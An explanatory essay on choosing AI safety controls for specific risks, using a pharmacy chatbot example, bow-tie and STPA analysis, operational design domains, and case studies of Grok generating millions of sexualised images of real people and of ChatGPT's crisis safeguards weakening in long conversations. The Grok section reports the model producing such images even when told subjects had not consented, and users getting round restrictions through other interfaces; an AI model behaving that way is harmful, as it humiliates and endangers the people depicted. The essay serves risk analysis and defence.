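# Matching Safety Controls to Specific Risks in AI Deployments

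## Why a control can work against one risk and fail against another

People who deploy an AI system usually add controls, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter that blocks certain answers, an employee who reads a draft before it goes out, or a limit on who may log in. Controls are also called safeguards, mitigations or interventions. Much of the vocabulary used for AI comes from engineers in nuclear power, aviation and medicine, who have worked with controls for decades.

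Each control interrupts a particular course of events, and only under certain conditions. A filter with an excellent record against one danger can therefore do almost nothing about another in the same product.

### The basic terms

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, which the pharmacy rents from another company. A customer with flu asks whether she can take a cold remedy on top of her usual painkiller. Both contain paracetamol, but the model fails to account for this and answers that the combination is fine. She believes it, takes full doses of both for several days, and damages her liver.

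The *hazard*, or potential source of harm, is a model that can give wrong advice about medicines. It exists from the day the chatbot opens, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Definitions vary slightly. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, defines a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the lessons of industrial disasters to AI, uses the term for a condition of the system that can lead to a loss. Either definition works as long as the hazard is kept separate from the harm.

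*Risk* is the probability of a particular harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writing safety standards. The paper contrasts it with ISO 31000, a general management standard that defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on any objective. Under the broader definition, the same risk register can list both a chatbot that embarrasses the pharmacy and one that injures a customer, while the Guide 51 definition keeps the focus on the injury.

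The *chain of events* is the series of steps from the hazard, through what people and systems do, to a harm to someone. In the pharmacy it runs from the question to the wrong answer, then to the customer's trust in it, the days of double dosing and the damaged liver. Kroll and colleagues object that accidents come from several factors acting together and seldom from a single line of causes. This case supports them, because two packets with different brand names and a closed pharmacy counter also contributed to the customer's injury. The chain is a simplification, but it is useful because a control could break it at any link, and an analyst can always add the branches.

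The *deployment context* covers who uses the system, for what, for how long, with which data, tools and permissions, and who can step in. If the same model is used in a hospital where a pharmacist reads each answer, the hazard is unchanged but the risk is much smaller. Safety engineers account for this dependence on context in their central document, the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A safety case written for one customer's deployment therefore does not carry over to the next customer's.

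*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the controls are in place, and there is nearly always some. Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy* that Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and that society's current values determine what counts as tolerable. Choosing controls therefore ends with judging whether the residual risk is tolerable.

### Where a control can act

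Ziosi and colleagues sort controls into data, model, system and ecosystem levels. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) describes three technical layers, which cover the training data, the model's internals and the software around it. For someone running a product, it helps to separate the organisation's own staff from the institutions outside it, which gives five places for controls: the training data, the model, the surrounding software, the staff and outside institutions.

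| Where the control acts | Example for the pharmacy chatbot | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer removes web pages with wrong dosing tables before training | How often the model learns a wrong dose |
| Model | The developer trains the model to ask what else the customer takes | How often an answer overlooks a second medicine |
| Surrounding software | A program compares each answer with a medicines database and blocks unsafe combinations | Whether a wrong answer reaches the customer |
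| People and organisation | A pharmacist answers all questions about combining medicines | Whether the customer has to rely on the model |
| Wider institutions | A law limits how many tablets a shop may sell at once | How much the customer can take, and so how bad the injury is |

Because the pharmacy rents its model, another company controls the first two rows, and the legislature controls the last. The pharmacy can change only its software and its staffing. The tablet limit lowers the risk even though it has nothing to do with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more serious example of this, in which the defences against biological attacks include controls on the reagents an attacker would need.

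Real responses often use controls in several of these places. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, describes the American response to image-based sexual abuse, the making or sharing of intimate images without consent. Under voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, AI developers agreed to remove nude images from the training data of certain models and to stress-test their models. Payment companies agreed to help cut off businesses that trade in such images, and Microsoft promised a pilot to remove copies of reported images from its search results. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 then required platforms to remove an image when the victim notifies them.

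These measures do not substitute for one another. Cleaner training data does not stop a former partner from posting a real photograph online. The duty to remove an image on notice covers that photograph, but only after someone has posted it.

### Three reasons for a mismatch

A control can fail because it acts on a different chain of events from the one that leads to the harm. A filter for insults, threats and obscenity would let the pharmacy's wrong answer through, because the answer is polite and well written. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing, in which an email lures the reader to a malicious link or attachment. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a phishing email looks like an ordinary email with a deadline and a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so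 a developer could only prevent the model from writing phishing emails by preventing it from writing emails at all. Email scanners and lists of blocked addresses act on the dangerous link, and they work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

Other controls address the right chain of events but depend on something the setting lacks. Review by a pharmacist requires a pharmacist on duty, even late at night. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse and close accounts, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can run a copy that the company can't monitor. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the international report by the policy institute IISD, notes that misuse of these open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. Some controls also depend on conversations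 being short. Long conversations erode the effect of safety training, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, so a control that works in a short test may fail a user who has been talking to the chatbot for hours.

Evidence that a system is safe in one setting may not apply in another. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that the pilots did not know about. A series of fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

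A control can also reduce the risk it targets while raising another. If the pharmacy makes its chatbot refuse every question about doses, the chatbot no longer gives wrong doses, but a parent with a feverish child at midnight has to guess. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same problem in biology, where a model that was certain never to help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives an example from administration, in which organisations automate decisions to curb deliberate discrimination by staff, but the automated system unintentionally produces worse outcomes for some groups.

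Drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents, Singhal adds that every control engineers introduce after a failure makes the system more complex, which can open new paths to the accident they wanted to prevent. This theoretical argument is a reason to check how a new control affects the rest of the system, but a rather weak reason to leave the control out.

### Is safety a property of the model?

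Much AI safety work focuses on the model itself. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests and hire red teams, testers who attack it to find weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this work cannot settle most safety questions because, with a few exceptions, nobody can pose such a question without specifying a context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that a model lacks the information needed to separate bad uses from good ones, because people who want to misuse it have no need to reveal their purpose. For example, the model has no way to determine whether an essay question is somebody's homework. Better training does not supply this information. Even if a model refused to write anything false, a propagandist could still have it summarise true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. This may be the more effective method on social media. Narayanan and Kapoor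 cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false content did.

The essay's claim is narrower than its title. It concerns misuse, but excludes copyrighted text that a model has memorised and material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. It does not cover reliance on flawed medical or legal advice, which is the kind of problem the pharmacy has, and they agree that studying the model makes sense there. They also say that red teaming and training models to refuse are not useless.

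After publication, Narayanan and Kapoor corrected one exception in their essay, which had listed intimate images made without consent among the things a model could properly refuse. A reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person pictured consented, so it can only refuse all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed and added that many developers find the blanket refusal worthwhile despite its drawbacks, whereas refusing to write any email would be hard to justify. So a crude control on the model can still be the right choice when wrongly refusing legitimate requests does little harm.

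Parts of the argument have also become weaker since 2024. The point about information is strongest when the model does only a small part of the job. An AI agent that researches the target, writes the email and builds the page behind the link has far more evidence of what the work is for, although a careful criminal can divide the work between several systems. On biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that the information was already on the internet and that the hard steps were in the laboratory. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and tightened their controls as a precaution.

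A broader, *sociotechnical* version of the view covers more than misuse. It holds that technology, people and organisations produce harm jointly, so fixing them one at a time may not reduce the harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws a comparison with Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The authorities treated the broken levees as the hazard and afterwards built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but depleted public services and other decayed infrastructure had also contributed to the disaster.

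Kroll and colleagues point out that an accident can happen even when every component works as its designers specified. One of their examples is a model used in the United States to allocate extra care to high-risk patients. It used the cost of patients' past care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure was hiding it.

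The organisation around a model can raise or lower the risk. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) contrasts a multinational with its own lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment platform that buys an off-the-shelf tool and has little capacity to oversee it. European law puts both in the same risk class.

The weakness of the sociotechnical view is that it can leave practitioners with the advice that everything matters. But its proponents do not reject controls on the model. Kroll and colleagues and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay both hold that good model properties are necessary but not enough to establish safety. The essay also cites research suggesting that controls on training data may be highly effective against certain harms from open-weight models. This makes sense because the effects of those controls remain in the weights when someone downloads them, while a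 filter on the company's server is not part of the download.

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some interventions belong at the model and others in the system or the deployment context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is the better rule for choosing controls, and the two essays are closer than their titles suggest. Work on the model directly addresses answers that are bad whatever the user wants them for, such as one that gives a wrong dose. But when an output is harmless until someone uses it to do harm, most of the protection has to be where it is used.

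Matching a control to a risk therefore starts with writing down the chain of events that leads to harm and the setting in which it occurs. The next step is to choose a control that breaks that chain, preferably by removing the hazard, and to check how it affects other risks. The team then tests the control against the specific risk, because a single score for the whole system can hide a gap, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reviews the match when the model, its users or its purpose changes.

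## Stating the risk as a chain of events

To check a control against a risk, a team needs to write down the risk in a form that shows where the control would act. Five pieces of information are usually enough: the hazard, the actor and their intent, the triggering event, the harm, and the person harmed. The statement for the pharmacy chatbot could read as follows.

> The model can overlook that two medicines share an ingredient. A customer with the flu asks whether she can combine them, and the chatbot answers that she can. She takes full doses of both for several days and damages her liver.

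Each part of the chain helps show which controls could work. The customer means no harm, so identity checks and account bans are useless here. The trigger is a wrong answer that reaches her, so a program that checks answers could help. She is both the user and the person harmed, so a warning on the screen would at least reach the right person. Often the person harmed is not the user. A woman whose photograph a stranger has altered may never have opened the tool he used, so a warning there might not reach her.

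Many measurements of AI systems cover only the hazard. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that a model's capabilities are a source of risk and not a risk in themselves. Analyses based on capability scores often leave out how attackers behave, whom they target and how the harm comes about. Touzet and colleagues want developers to lay out the causal steps from hazard to harm first, and then to estimate how likely and how severe each path is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which studies far larger dangers, similarly says that an assessor should ask whether the barriers in place act on the particular mechanism and would still work in the conditions at hand. The assessor can't answer that question unless the description of the risk includes its mechanism.

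A label such as "misuse" doesn't describe how the harm happens. At the pharmacy it could mean a teenager who asks how much cough syrup produces a high, a stranger who tricks the chatbot into revealing another customer's prescriptions, or an employee who reads her neighbour's chats. A filter on questions about drug abuse addresses only the first of these, but a risk register with the line "misuse: content filter in place" would look complete.

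"Bias" has the same defect. The developers of the American model that allocated extra care, described in the previous section, were worried about bias and still built it in. A full statement of the risk would have been roughly this: the model ranks patients by their past spending; a hospital with no ill intent gives extra care according to rank; a Black patient who is as ill as a white patient, but has spent less, does not get the extra care. Anyone writing that statement has to name the measure that caused the bias. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, since someone must suspect the measure before they can write it down. But having to complete the phrase "the model ranks patients by" at least prompts developers to examine the measure.

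How finely to divide risks is a matter of judgement, but a sensible rule is to split a statement only when its parts require different controls. The pharmacy needs separate entries for the teenager and the employee because those risks require different controls, but it can use one entry for all pairs of medicines that contain paracetamol because the same database check covers them.

### Bow-tie analysis

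Bow-tie analysis turns a risk stated as a chain of events into a diagram on which every control must be placed. Causes on the left lead to a single event in the middle, and its consequences spread out to the right, forming the shape of a bow tie. The instructions are short enough to use in an interview, and *The Perils of Agency* (2026) used them with developers of AI agents.

The analyst starts with the *top event*, the event in the middle of the chain. It should be the moment when something has gone wrong but no one has been hurt yet. For the pharmacy, this is when a customer receives an answer that approves an unsafe combination.

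The causes go on the left next. The model may overlook the shared ingredient. The customer may not mention the cold remedy, because she doesn't think of it as a medicine. It helps to keep asking why each cause would arise. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, describes this questioning as part of a related technique, the fishbone method, and advises covering technical, human and organisational causes. The consequences go on the right, such as the liver damage, or a second injury if she passes the advice on to her husband.

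The analyst then places the controls on the lines. A *preventive control* sits between a cause and the top event and makes the event less likely. The program that compares answers with a medicines database belongs on the line from the first cause. It has no effect on the second cause, because it can't check a medicine that the customer never mentioned. The chatbot needs to ask her whether she is taking anything else, including cold and flu remedies. A *recovery control* sits between the top event and a consequence and limits the damage. The pharmacy could recheck each day's answers overnight and phone the customers who received a wrong one. The legal limit on tablets per sale is also a recovery control.

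Any line without a control in the finished diagram is a gap. The diagram also shows which controls do not act on this risk, however good their record elsewhere, because they fit on no line. The filter for insults and obscenity is one example.

*ReSonAte* (2021), a framework for assessing the risk of autonomous systems while they run, formally defines the rules of the diagram. Each diagram has exactly one top event. Every barrier sits on a line that joins the top event to a threat or a consequence, and lines may branch or join only at the top event. In one example, an emergency braking system is a recovery control because the top event is still harmless if the system overrides the vehicle's main controller in time.

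These rules make it possible to add numbers to the diagram. Suppose a cause arises 100 times a month, the preventive control stops 90 of those cases, and the recovery control prevents harm in half of the remaining ten. Five cases a month then end in harm. *ReSonAte* lets the chance that a barrier works vary with the state of the system, which is more realistic than a fixed success rate.

The choice of top event matters because it determines which controls count as preventive. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI, gives the example of an AI system providing information on how to make bioweapons. It lists filtering training data and red teaming as preventive controls. Its reactive controls are censoring model outputs and "know-your-customer" policies, under which a company verifies who its customers are.

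That placement is doubtful. If the top event is that the information reaches a user, a filter that blocks the answer and an identity check at sign-up both act before it. The filter is a recovery control only if the top event is that the model composes the text. Red teaming doesn't fit well on either side, because finding a weakness prevents nothing until somebody fixes it. A team can reasonably choose more than one top event, but it has to write down which one it chose. Otherwise two people may count the same filter on different sides of the diagram, making both sides look protected.

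The bow-tie's simplicity also limits what it can show. Two causes that do harm only in combination have no natural place on it, because their lines may not join before the middle. Kroll and colleagues raised this objection against chains in general. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* recommends *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) for complex systems, because STPA includes interactions between components among the causes.

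In STPA, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, including the commands each controller sends and the information that comes back. The analyst then considers whether each command could lead to harm if it is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or stops too soon. At the pharmacy, the chief pharmacist can switch off the chatbot's answers on a topic, but if customers' complaints go to the marketing department, she never learns that she should. The chatbot, the switch and the complaints form all work as designed, so a bow-tie that covers only broken parts would miss the problem. STPA takes more effort, so it makes sense to draw the bow-tie first and use STPA where several people and systems interact.

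### Grok's image tool, January and February 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which also owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. In late 2025, users began replying to other people's photographs and asking Grok to undress the person in them. The account then posted the altered picture publicly. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that simple, direct requests were enough to get these pictures, and that 95% of the posts that addressed Grok were replies to somebody else's post.

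The number of images Grok posted rose steeply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the Grok account in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Their *New York Times* estimate, which they call conservative, is that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, put the number of sexualised images of men, women and children at just over three million. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated from this to a total of more than 23,000.

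Both totals count sexualised images whether or not the people shown consented, because consent can't be determined from a picture. The Center's definition includes swimwear, so some of the three million may be pictures that people requested of themselves. The scale is still far beyond earlier cases. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports a separate 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour from Grok's account, compared with an average of 79 an hour for the five other leading sites.

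This risk could be stated as a chain of events. Grok can turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual one. A user of X who wants to humiliate a woman, or simply to look at her undressed, replies to her photograph with a short request. Grok's account publishes the result under her post, and she suffers humiliation and harassment. The table matches the measures that X used to the links in this chain.

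| Link in the chain | Measure | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Photo uploaded | No new measure among those X announced | Any photograph on X could serve as material |
| Request made | From 9 January, only paying subscribers could request images on X | Subscribers on X, and everyone on Grok's separate app and website |
| Image generated | From 14 January, a block on editing real people into revealing clothing through Grok's account on X | The app and website, and clothing outside the block |
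| Image posted | Matching against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and removal of illegal posts | New images, which have no fingerprint on file yet |
| Person harmed | Suspension of accounts and work with the police | The harm has already happened |

If the top event is that Grok generates the picture, the first three rows list the preventive controls and the last two list the recovery controls. The fingerprints were designed for a related risk, people re-uploading known images, whereas Grok was producing new ones by the million. Victims who sought removal told Nolan that their reports to X often went unanswered and the images stayed up.

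The limit to paying subscribers drew the most argument. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), makes the best case for it. Subscribers are traceable, and having to provide billing details makes it harder to run several accounts or come back after a ban. Payment in cryptocurrency weakens the effect, though even that puts off casual users. CIR wanted the paywall only in combination with other safeguards. The limit also significantly reduced the number of public images, according to Conger and colleagues, and women are harmed less when fewer such images appear under their posts.

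The British government called X's decision to limit Grok's image generation to paid users insulting to victims of misogyny and sexual violence. It complained that X had merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service, Gilmour (2026) reported in *X limits Grok AI image generation feature to paid users*. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that identifying an offender helps only after Grok has made the image. Ashley St. Clair, one of the women targeted, said many of the accounts attacking her were already verified.

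According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If the 22% held throughout the nine-day peak, verified users alone produced about 970,000 images, three times as many as all users together in the nine days before. So the paywall could remove most of the volume and still leave a very large problem. The government was right that the hazard was unchanged, since Grok could still make the same images. But the paywall wasn't necessarily worthless, because it acts on anonymous and casual users. A team that had written "anonymous user" into its risk statement could have predicted both its effect and its limits.

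The second measure restricted the images themselves. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users, as Mahima Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. In AI Forensics' sample of 20,000 images from the turn of the year, 53% showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January the share on X had fallen below 10%.

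It is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the paywall and how much to filtering. The fall came after the paywall and no later than the day of the announcement. But a paywall alone would mainly reduce the number of images, while a drop in the *share* of undressed people suggests that X was already filtering content. The filter followed the announcement's wording fairly closely. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The harm lies in sexualising someone without her consent, and a list of garments is only a rough proxy for that.

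Meanwhile the separate app and website remained open. CIR found that the website required no login, bank card or proof of age, and a CIR staff member used it to edit a childhood photograph of themselves so that they appeared in a bikini. On 19 January AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that users could avoid the restrictions on X by going to the website or to Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. When her outlet requested a sexual image on 20 January, Grok declined and described the new blocks. A chatbot's description of its own controls is poor evidence that they work, and the 2,000 conversations contradict this one.

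The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a Reuters test in which nine reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another to Grok. They described the subjects as friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to the edit. Because the reporters wrote these scenarios themselves, they knew whether the person pictured had consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the purpose was to degrade them. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok did so for 29 of 43 prompts. Reuters could not determine whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts every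 time.

These results complicate the previous section's argument that a model cannot refuse such requests selectively because it has no information about consent. Here the prompt said that the person had not consented, and Grok usually made the picture anyway. Still, a control that reacts to stated non-consent would catch only abusers who admit it, and the rest would learn to leave that sentence out. A general refusal to put real people into revealing clothes doesn't depend on the user's honesty, and it is closer to what the rival chatbots seem to do.

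The tests and the fall in public images are compatible because they concern different chains of events. In one, the picture appears under the victim's post within minutes. In the other, someone makes it in private and then keeps it, sends it to colleagues or trades it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) describes a severe case of the private chain, in which users of a dark web forum boasted of making sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 with Grok Imagine, and the foundation's analysts found criminal images that appeared to come from the tool. Restrictions on Grok's public account do not prevent people from making images in private. An assessor who looked only at X in mid-January would have seen a success and, working from an entry that read "risk: sexual deepfakes", would have had no reason to look further.

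X's own risk reports had a similar gap. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X, as a very large platform, to assess its risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined the three annual reports X had produced and found that none assessed Grok. The reports treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to the platform, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Age checks protect children who might see something harmful, but they can't protect a child in a photograph that an adult uploads. Stating who would be harmed would have made this difference clear.

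Ofcom, the British media regulator, has since separated the two questions. In October 2026, after X changed its systems to keep pornography from under-18s and unverified users, Ofcom said the rest of its investigation would focus on illegal content and complaint handling, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had not yet decided whether X had met its duties. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect.

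### Outsiders and insiders

Every measure in the Grok case depends on the abuser being a customer. An employee who could run the image model directly would need no subscription, and their requests would not pass through a filter on the public account. The risk statement should include the actor's position as well as their intent, because two people who want the same thing may have quite different access.

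An outsider who misuses an AI system typically lacks some ability and hopes to get it from the model. The standard example is someone with no training in biology who wants to make a weapon. The developer can train the model to refuse, remove dangerous material from the training data, or close the account. These controls do not help much against an insider, who starts with access and often with authority. A government leader who uses AI to watch dissidents, or the head of an AI company who uses its best model to gain political power, may be fully entitled to log in. Better computer security does not help much either, because it keeps thieves from copying the model and an insider has no need to steal it.

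Model-level controls offer some protection against insiders. If the model refuses to help plan a coup, the insider needs a version without the refusal training, and the company can require several people to approve access to such versions. These controls work best when the request is conspicuously harmful. Sorting a list of citizens by how often they criticise the government looks like ordinary data work, so a model may well do it.

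The pharmacy has the same problem on a small scale. The employee who reads her neighbour's chats has a valid password, so a stricter login for customers wouldn't stop her. The pharmacy could restrict staff to the conversations they are handling and have someone else review a log of who opened what. But if the owner decided to sell the chats to an insurance company, the owner could rewrite the access rules and dismiss the person who reviews the log. Only controls the owner can't switch off would remain, such as a privacy regulator with the power to inspect, or a legal duty to tell customers where their data goes.

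## Recording the setting in which the control must work

The pharmacy's overnight check of its chatbot's answers works because somebody is there the next morning to phone the customer. If the chatbot gives its wrong answer on the Friday before a long weekend, nobody calls until Tuesday, and by then the customer has taken double doses for four days. The hazard and the control are the same in both cases, but the control fails in the second because the pharmacy is closed. An assessor therefore needs the setting recorded next to the statement of the risk.

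### The context record

Five entries cover most of what decides whether a control can work. The table fills them in for the pharmacy.

| What to record | Entry for the pharmacy chatbot | Controls that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Users and their vulnerabilities | Anyone who visits the website, including teenagers, people who are ill and carers asking for someone else. Nobody checks ages. | Extra protection for minors or patients |
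| Length and language of use | Most chats end within ten messages. The longest last month ran to 160. One in five is in Spanish. | Safety training and filters that the team tested only on short chats in English |
| Tools and data within reach | A medicines database, customers' prescriptions and web search | Limits on access, and filtering of training data, since a web search can bring back what the developer removed |
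| Model weights | The developer keeps them and can change or withdraw the model | Monitoring, account bans and later repairs |
| Who can intervene, and how fast | A pharmacist by phone, nine to six on weekdays. Nobody reads chats as they happen. | Anything that relies on a person |

The entries should come from chat logs and staff rotas where these exist, because a team can be wrong about how people use its product. The longest conversations matter more than the average length. If 99% of chats end within ten messages, a team that looks only at the average will miss the customer who has been writing for three hours and may be the one in trouble. Where nobody knows the answer, the team should write "unknown" and choose controls that would work under the less favourable answer. For example, a pharmacy that doesn't check ages has to assume that some of its users are 14.

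The entry on intervention needs a time as well as a name. A control that relies on a person can prevent a harm only if

> time to notice + time to act < time until it is too late to prevent the harm.

On a weekday, the pharmacy needs about twelve hours to notice a wrong answer and another hour to reach the customer, while the damage to her liver builds up over several days. Over the long weekend, the pharmacy's response would come too late. The same problem arises with an AI agent that has permission to send payments, since the money may be gone in seconds. Staff can't respond that fast on any rota, so the check has to come before the payment.

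### The operational design domain

Engineers who build self-driving cars use a standard record of this kind, the *operational design domain*, which describes the conditions in which an automated system should work properly. A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm, so a safety claim has to specify the road and the weather. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending operational design domains from cars to AI in general. She argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without such limits, because it has too many possible uses, and she wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

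"Our chatbot is safe" gives an assessor nothing to check. A claim with a domain might read:

> The answer check blocks unsafe combinations of medicines when the question is in English, the chat has no more than 30 messages, and the database is less than a week old.

Each condition suggests a test. Each also raises the question of what happens when a customer writes in Spanish or sends a thirty-first message.

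Khlaaf sorts the conditions into five categories: the application, the people involved, the technical ways a harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. She also wants assessors to state the role of the "human in the loop", such as correcting errors, taking responsibility, slowing the process down or merely being a "warm body". Her categories cover language and health but not how long a person uses the system. She invites additions, and the ChatGPT case below is a good reason to add this one.

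*Position: A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture* (2026) formalizes the idea for agents built on language models. It uses *W* for all possible states of the world and *W*<sub>ODD</sub> ⊆ *W* for those in which the system has been certified. One layer of software is meant to keep the system inside *W*<sub>ODD</sub>. It blocks plans that would leave the domain and moves the system to a minimal-risk state if it leaves anyway. The layer below assumes that the system is inside the domain, so its guarantees no longer hold outside it, however capable the system is.

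The domain depends on what the robot is allowed to do as well as what it can do. A robot may be able to get through a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy may close the corridor to it at certain hours. Some conditions can also fall inside the domain only with a restriction. For example, a badly lit corridor can stay inside the domain as long as the robot keeps below a maximum speed. The software uses an estimate of the world to determine whether it is inside the domain, and the result may be unreliable once conditions drift from those at certification. The paper identifies this weakness as an open problem.

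Software can measure some conditions of a chatbot's use, such as how many messages a user has sent or whether they have logged in. It is much harder to determine whether a question is on topic, and companies often leave this to the model by describing its job in the instructions. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested this approach by giving models a specific job and measuring whether they accepted the requests that belonged to it and refused the rest, across several domains and languages. Even the strongest models were far from reliable. Two prompting techniques, which ground the model in the user's query or in its instructions, improved refusals substantially. Models have advanced a good deal since September 2025, so the failure rates are probably out of date. But describing a domain in the instructions does not guarantee that the model will stay within it, so a team should test this in its own product.

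In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced disturbing replies late in a long session with a journalist. The company acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone and temporarily capped their length, as Morrin (2026) recounts in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. The cap kept users within the conditions in which the chatbot behaved well, but it suits some users better than others. A chatbot can't stop talking to someone who is thinking about suicide as safely as a car that leaves its domain can pull over. Morrin, a psychiatric researcher, points to evidence from psychotherapy and crisis lines that abrupt endings can do harm, but concedes that none of it proves any particular chatbot rule harmful.

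### Crisis safeguards in ChatGPT

*Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2025, describes how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. Since early 2023 the company had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and to answer with empathy. Separate classifiers, programs that score text for danger, blocked replies that went against this training. ChatGPT referred people to the 988 crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain and to an online directory of crisis lines elsewhere. In very long sessions it suggested a break.

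The company then acknowledged that these safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let it through. In the terms used earlier, the safeguards' domain was short conversations, and nothing limited people in crisis to those.

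On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued the company. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* accuses it of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI disputes the allegations that follow. Raine talked to ChatGPT for months. His parents say it validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about self-harm. Fortune (2025) reported that it sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

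According to Tech Policy Press, the complaint states that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. It also states that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations and flag messages for human review, and already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material. An amended complaint in October 2025 added that the company had relaxed its self-harm safeguards in the months before the death (Ostrovsky, 2025).

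If the figures are right, the system had plenty of evidence. A control that acted only on single messages scoring above 90% would have missed 354 of the 377 flagged messages, whereas one that counted flags per user would have had a strong signal long before the last one. Somebody would still have had to act on that signal. In its August statement, OpenAI described human review for users who were planning to harm others, with the police as a last resort. It described no such review for self-harm and said it did not refer those cases to the police, out of respect for people's privacy. There are good reasons for that choice, but it meant that safety depended heavily on the model's replies and the user's willingness to seek help.

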